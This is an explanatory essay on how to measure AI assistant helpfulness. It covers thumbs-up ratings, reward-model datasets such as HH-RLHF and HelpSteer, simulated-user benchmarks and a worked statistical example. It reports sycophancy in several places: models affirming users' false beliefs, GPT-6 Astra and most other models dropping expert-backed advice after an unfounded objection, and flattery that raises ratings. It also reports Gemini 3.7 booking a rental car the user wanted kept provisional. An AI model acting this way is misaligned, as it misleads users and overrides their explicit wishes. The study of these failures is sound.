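The researchers looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one example, a model confirms a user's theory that their colleagues are spying on them. In another, a user asks for the exact wording of messages to a partner and sends them unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 read the conversations and rated each risk from none to severe. In a check, its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

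Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To compare risk with approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, interactions with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than the sample average, and the pattern was similar across topics.

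Ratings were mixed in conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs up was still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but far below average where they had acted or judged in ways that went against their own values. Users in the second group often expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then felt that the words weren't really theirs. Users appear to give lower ratings when they recognise the harm, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the assistant has helped them see the truth. Most of the users with distorted beliefs showed no regret, so they might give the same rating if asked again a month later.

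The comparison has limits. A model decided which conversations risked distortion, and a conversation with that risk didn't necessarily harm the user. Users gave a thumbs up or down to a whole conversation, so they may have liked some part other than the risky one. The researchers also don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful response. People who leave ratings are unusual, though the average also comes from such people.

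Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would correct the problem. They created 360 prompts that tempt a model to take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the best-scoring response from larger and larger groups, using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The share of risky responses selected changed little as the groups grew. This suggests the reward model was less biased towards them than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggest users are, but that training a model with it wouldn't reliably remove the behaviour. The result is approximate because the model that labelled the responses was inconsistent. The prompts also weren't typical of real use.

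### Do users know what is good for them?

However, users may understand their own interests better than researchers do. Speed and verified steps are easy to measure, but they may not be what users care about. A programmer might accept a task taking 119 minutes instead of 100 if the work is much less tiring. One participant in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some also said that the quality of their code or the amount of documentation they wrote differed when they used AI, which task times don't measure.

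Satisfaction is also part of being helped. Someone who feels insulted by a correct response may stop asking, and then they no longer benefit from the assistant's accuracy. People also have good reasons to let others decide things for them. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an assistant, like deferring to a doctor, isn't a problem in itself, and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

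This reply works well when users know what they are getting. A programmer who uses AI because it is less tiring, knowing that it is slower, has made a choice that nobody else needs to correct. But the programmers in the first trial thought AI had made them faster. Their preference rested partly on a mistake, and some might have changed their minds after seeing the times. A user who gives a thumbs up to a false diagnosis is mistaken in the same way. A developer can respect people's preferences without treating their factual beliefs as correct.

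The practical test is whether people keep their opinion once they know the result. A developer can ask for a rating straight after the conversation and again when the user has cooked the meal, sent the application or had the code reviewed. Without the second rating, even sincere answers may be weak evidence that the assistant helped. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people chose a book, some after talking with an AI that tried to influence their choice. Those people were as confident as the others that their book suited them. The persuasion may not have made the matches worse, but the participants hadn't read the books yet.

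Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 on the effects of sustained AI use. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to people's wellbeing, although participants in one of them, by Luettgau and colleagues, readily followed the AI's personal advice.

### Which tasks make ratings trustworthy

Ratings are most trustworthy when the person giving them needs the result and can see it. Someone whose spreadsheet formula now works, or who has just eaten pancakes made from the assistant's recipe, is unlikely to be wrong about whether the assistant helped. For matters of taste, such as which of two wedding speeches sounds more like the speaker, the user's opinion determines which answer is better, so an outside check would add nothing.

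Ratings are least trustworthy when the user learns the result late or never, as with medical or financial advice, and when the user hopes for a particular answer. A person who asks whether their novel is good or their partner is to blame can easily mistake agreement for insight. In the week of Claude conversations, about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health carried at least a moderate risk of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, the most common use.

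Programmers can judge some of an assistant's benefits better than others. They can run the code and see that it works, so a high rating is good evidence that the assistant solved the problem. But they don't know how long the work would have taken without the assistant, so their rating of the time saved is little better than a guess.

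## Choosing and combining measures for a given claim

A developer who says that version B of an assistant is "more helpful" than version A may mean that people prefer its responses or that they get more done with it. The coding and voice-assistant studies showed that evidence for one can be weak evidence for the other, so it makes sense to decide what to claim before choosing a measure.

### From a claim to a measure

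The first step is to write the claim as a sentence that a result could contradict, naming the people and tasks it covers, such as "People who use our assistant to plan meals prefer B's responses to A's." Doing so often shows that the data at hand don't fit. For example, crowdworkers' choices about history questions can't contradict a claim about meal planning. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, say that developers would ideally collect preference data for each application but in practice often reuse a few public datasets.

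The next step is to pick a measure that could prove the claim false. If a developer would still say that people finish more work with B after B lost most of its comparisons, comparisons are the wrong test of that claim.

| Claim | Measure that could prove it false | The claim is unsupported if |
|---|---|---|
| This training method fits human choices better than that one | Pair accuracy on held-out pairs, with the same starting model and several training runs per method | The gap between methods is no larger than the gaps between runs |
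| Users prefer the new version | Blind comparisons by users on their own requests | The margin of error for the win rate includes 50% |
| Users finish more work | A trial that assigns users to versions at random and checks the results independently | The margin of error for the difference includes zero |
| Nothing got worse since the last release | A separate test for each important skill, known fault and group of users | Any score may have fallen by more than a limit set in advance |

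The last claim is the hardest to support because no set of tests covers everything. OpenAI's stored tests missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update because none of them measured it. A developer can check a narrower claim, such as "none of these 40 scores fell by more than 2 points." If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two of the 40 will fail even when nothing has changed, so it's worth rerunning a failed test with new prompts before blocking a release.

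Developers should also decide in advance what to do if the measures disagree, because afterwards it's tempting to trust whichever one favours the release. For example, they might agree that a serious loss of accuracy blocks a release regardless of the ratings, and that fresh ratings outweigh stored pairs for any claim about current responses. If ratings rise and task results don't, they can claim only that raters prefer the new responses. Averaging the measures into one score is a poor solution, because a large rise in ratings could hide a drop in task results.

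### What the measures cost and how to game them

| Measure | Cost and speed | Repeatability | Freshness | Exposure in training | Easy way to score higher without helping more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | Often under an hour of computing | Nearly exact | Fixed when collected | High once public | Train on similar pairs |
| Judge model on new responses | Hours of computing | Good if the judge stays the same | Current responses | High if the prompts are public | Write in the judge's favourite style |
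| Paid blind comparisons | Thousands of dollars, days | Depends on the raters | Current responses | Low if the prompts are private | Write longer, more confident responses |
| Thumbs up or down | Almost free, continuous | Depends on who clicks | Current use | High if the developer trains on the clicks | Flatter the user |
| Trial with real tasks | Tens of thousands of dollars, weeks | Depends on the participants | Current use | Low if the checks are hidden | Complete the checked steps and neglect the rest |
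| Simulated users | Hours or days of computing | Good if the simulator and judge stay the same | Current responses | High once public | Suit the judge model |

The costs in the table are rough. For scale, Song and colleagues scored all 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs in 9.7 hours of computing on an A100 data-centre chip, even though they ran a 9-billion-parameter model 16 times per pair. At that rate, the 8,552 test pairs would take about half an hour.

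Human judgments are expensive. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They don't give a price per comparison, but if we assume a careful one takes five minutes, 1,000 comparisons take about 83 hours and cost about $2,300 to $7,500 in pay. Having three people judge each pair triples that. Strict quality control adds more, because the developer also pays for the judgments it discards.

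Scoring responses separately can take less labour than comparing them in pairs when each prompt has many responses. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. This advantage doesn't apply to a developer comparing two versions, who has only one pair per prompt.

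Trials with real tasks are the most expensive because each result takes a long time to produce. METR's second trial paid programmers $50 an hour. At that rate, 2,000 half-hour tasks would cost $50,000, not including the cost of checking the results. A developer can save money by using stored pairs and judge models to reject bad versions, then spending the human budget on the one or two that might be released.

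### When a model has already seen the test

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well because it has memorized them. HH-RLHF has been public since 2022, and some later datasets reuse its prompts, so a developer who has never downloaded it may still have trained a model on part of it.

A model can also gain an advantage by training on choices from the same source as the test pairs, even if it has seen none of those pairs. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models from the same Llama 3 model, one on their own dataset and the other on HH-RLHF. They tested both on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, and on a group of older test sets that includes two from Anthropic.

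| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on older test sets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 68.8% |

The reward model trained on HH-RLHF was 15 points behind on one test and 2 points ahead on the other. Wang and colleagues left the older sets out of their main results partly because models trained on the matching data have an advantage on them. They also suspected label errors, since even those models often can't score above 70%. Both reasons are sound, but the decision also benefited Wang and colleagues, because their own model did worse on the older sets. They searched for the best weights for combining their model's ratings into one score, which would have inflated its RewardBench result if they used RewardBench for the search.

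Accidental patterns in a test can have a similar effect. In some RewardBench maths questions, the chosen response puts its answer in a box and the rejected one puts it after a heading, so a reward model can pick the right one without doing any maths. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models scored above 95% by 2025. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after training.

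Verhoeven and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of whether a reward model got a PRISM pair right was which models had written the responses. The reward models had apparently learned to recognise the style of popular assistants. Such a reward model could do well on pairs from different assistants and still be poor at choosing between two drafts from the same one. Testing it on pairs written by a single model would reveal this.

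The best protection is a private set of prompts that the developer replaces regularly. To check a public test, a developer can collect a few hundred new pairs in the same way and compare scores on the old and new pairs. If one model's score drops much more than other models' scores, that model probably had some advantage on the old pairs.

### When to use HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is still a reasonable choice for comparing a new training method with one from an earlier paper that used it. The results are comparable if the researchers use the same half of the dataset, the same test pairs and the same scoring rule as that paper. On a new dataset, they would have to rerun the old method, which is better but may be impossible if its code isn't public.

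The dataset also suits small controlled experiments, such as the one in which Song and colleagues cleaned the training labels and raised pair accuracy by half a point. The experiment tested whether cleaning the data changes what a model learns from it, and the dataset's age hardly matters for that purpose. Half a point is too small a difference to justify choosing one assistant over another.

HH-RLHF is the wrong choice for ranking current assistants. Pair accuracy doesn't involve their responses, and comparing their responses with the stored ones would do little to separate them, because nearly all current assistants should win. A high score may also reflect training on the same crowdworkers' choices. Using HH-RLHF therefore doesn't test a paper's claim that its assistant is among the most helpful available.

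### What the newer datasets add

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (2024) contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Raters scored every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With these scores, a developer can see whether a reward model favours a response because it is correct or because it is long, which a choice between two responses alone doesn't show. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, which may partly be a halo effect, and only 0.06 with verbosity.

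At least three people rated each response, and Wang and colleagues discarded about half of the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.71 after they clarified the instructions and removed unreliable raters. It reached 0.79 after they also dropped the responses raters disagreed about most. Some of those disagreements were probably matters of taste, so the finished dataset overstates how much people agree.

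**HelpSteer3-Preference** (2025) has 40,476 comparisons and covers science, programming and 13 languages besides English. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science questions and work experience for the programming ones. They could search the web to check facts, unlike the crowdworkers in the misconceptions experiment, and had to explain each choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues again kept only the three judgments that agreed best, so their agreement figure of 0.89 doesn't show how well ordinary raters agree. The responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so they are much better than those in HH-RLHF but two years behind current assistants.

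**Community Alignment**, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta released, is the best of these datasets for studying how people differ. It has 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. If seven people choose one response and three choose another, a developer can see that opinion is divided instead of treating the three as mistaken. A developer can't see this in HH-RLHF because only one person judged each prompt.

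Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found that the English responses of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences about values. For example, when someone says they are struggling with a loss, some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. So the researchers asked a single model for responses with diverse values. Training on these responses to favour particular values succeeded far more often than training on responses from all 21 models.

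**RewardBench 2** (2025) tests whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, and checked that none appeared in twenty common tests of assistants. One section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. The test doesn't measure what people prefer. In some sections, language models helped decide which responses were correct. Because the test is now public, newer models could also train on it, despite the check for overlap.

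In papers from July 2026, Song and colleagues audited HelpSteer2, and Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on Community Alignment. All four of these datasets are better than HH-RLHF for developing a reward model for a current assistant. But none contains that assistant's responses, so a claim about users still requires new evidence.

### Simulated users

A language model can play the part of a user, which lets a developer test whole conversations without paying people to have them. In the largest recent example, from October 2026, *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks in health, programming, maths tutoring, finance, customer service and travel. Several simulated users brought the same task to each model, and each user followed a private card describing what they knew and how they liked to be helped. For example, one programmer wanted plain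 language and another wanted detailed code.

Deng and colleagues scored whether the assistant completed the task separately from whether it met the needs the user had expressed. In 43.8% of 4,594 programming conversations where the code passed its tests, the assistant left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. For the user who wanted plain language, the figure was 66.7%.

The models' rankings for tasks and needs differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 came first for tasks and fifth for needs, while GPT-6 Sol came 15th for tasks and second for needs. In one travel conversation, Gemini 3.7 booked a rental car after the user had asked to keep it provisional. It got full marks for the task and none for the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first and got full marks for both.

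A high score for meeting a client's needs isn't always a good sign. When a simulated client objected to GPT-6 Astra's investment recommendation without offering any new facts, Astra withdrew it. Astra's score on the experts' criteria fell from 64.8 to 53.4, yet it got full marks for meeting the client's needs. Of the 17 models that had started with the answer the experts preferred, 16 abandoned it after the objection. Other answers might have been defensible, as Deng and colleagues point out, but these reversals look a lot like the sycophancy that distorts human ratings.

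Another weakness is that GPT-6 Luna, one of the 20 models tested, did most of the grading that required a language model. OpenAI's models took the first four places for needs. They may deserve those places, but there is evidence that judge models can favour their own developer's responses, so a judge from another company would be a useful check. The programming task scores are less exposed to this bias because they come from running the code.

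An automatic audit found that about 96% of the simulated users in five of the six areas behaved as their cards required. That doesn't show that real people with those traits would behave the same way. Simulated users are most useful for finding problems, such as an assistant booking things without asking, that a developer can then look for with real users.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer trains two versions of an assistant from the same starting model, each with a different method. All the results below are invented.

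| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy on 8,552 HH-RLHF test pairs | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Wins in 1,000 blind comparisons by paid raters | 42% | 58% |
| Tasks completed by users, 1,000 per version | 60% | 61% |

The results don't establish that **B's training method fits human choices better**. B got about 34 more pairs right, and each score has a standard error of half a point. Because both versions judged the same pairs, the developer can learn more by counting the pairs that only one version got right than by comparing the two margins of error. If there are 200 such pairs, B got 117 of them right and A got 83, which would be unlikely by chance. If there are 800, the split is 417 to 383, which could easily be chance. Either way, the developer ran each training method only once, so a lucky run could explain the gap. The developer should train each version several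 more times and look at the helpfulness pairs separately.

**"People prefer B."** The comparisons support this for these raters and prompts. The 95% interval for the win rate is about 55% to 61% if the comparisons are independent. If 20 raters made 50 choices each, with a correlation of 0.05 between choices by the same rater, the interval widens to about 52% to 64%, which still excludes 50%. It is less certain that users prefer B, because the raters didn't need the answers. To test this, the developer could show a sample of consenting users both versions' responses to their own requests.

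**"Users finish more work with B."** The trial doesn't support this. B's completion rate was 1 point higher, but the interval runs from 3.3 points in A's favour to 5.3 points in B's. The versions may be equally good, but the trial can't rule out a difference large enough to matter. Detecting a true gain of 1 point would take about 37,000 tasks per version, so the developer should first decide whether so small a gain is worth the money. A measure of time or effort might show a benefit that completion rates miss.

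**"Nothing got worse."** The results don't support this claim either. B's task completion rate could be 3 points lower, and nobody has tested for particular faults. B could also be worse for one group, such as people who ask for short answers, even if it is better overall.

Suppose the developer had decided beforehand to release B if people preferred it and the trial ruled out a fall of more than 2 points in task completion. B meets the first condition but not the second, so the developer should wait. If B's lead stayed at 1 point, about 2,000 tasks per version would be enough to meet the second condition. The developer should set the new number of tasks in advance, because checking after every few tasks and stopping when the results look good makes B more likely to pass by luck.

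In the meantime, someone should read a sample of the comparisons to find out why B won, checking whether its responses are longer or more flattering and whether their facts are right. This would cost little. If B mostly wins by agreeing with people who are wrong, a bigger trial would be a waste of money. If its explanations are clearer, the next trial could ask users to repeat a task a week later without help, since that might show a benefit that completing it once does not. Until then, the developer can accurately say that paid raters preferred B in 58% of blind comparisons, but shouldn't advertise that B helps people get more done.
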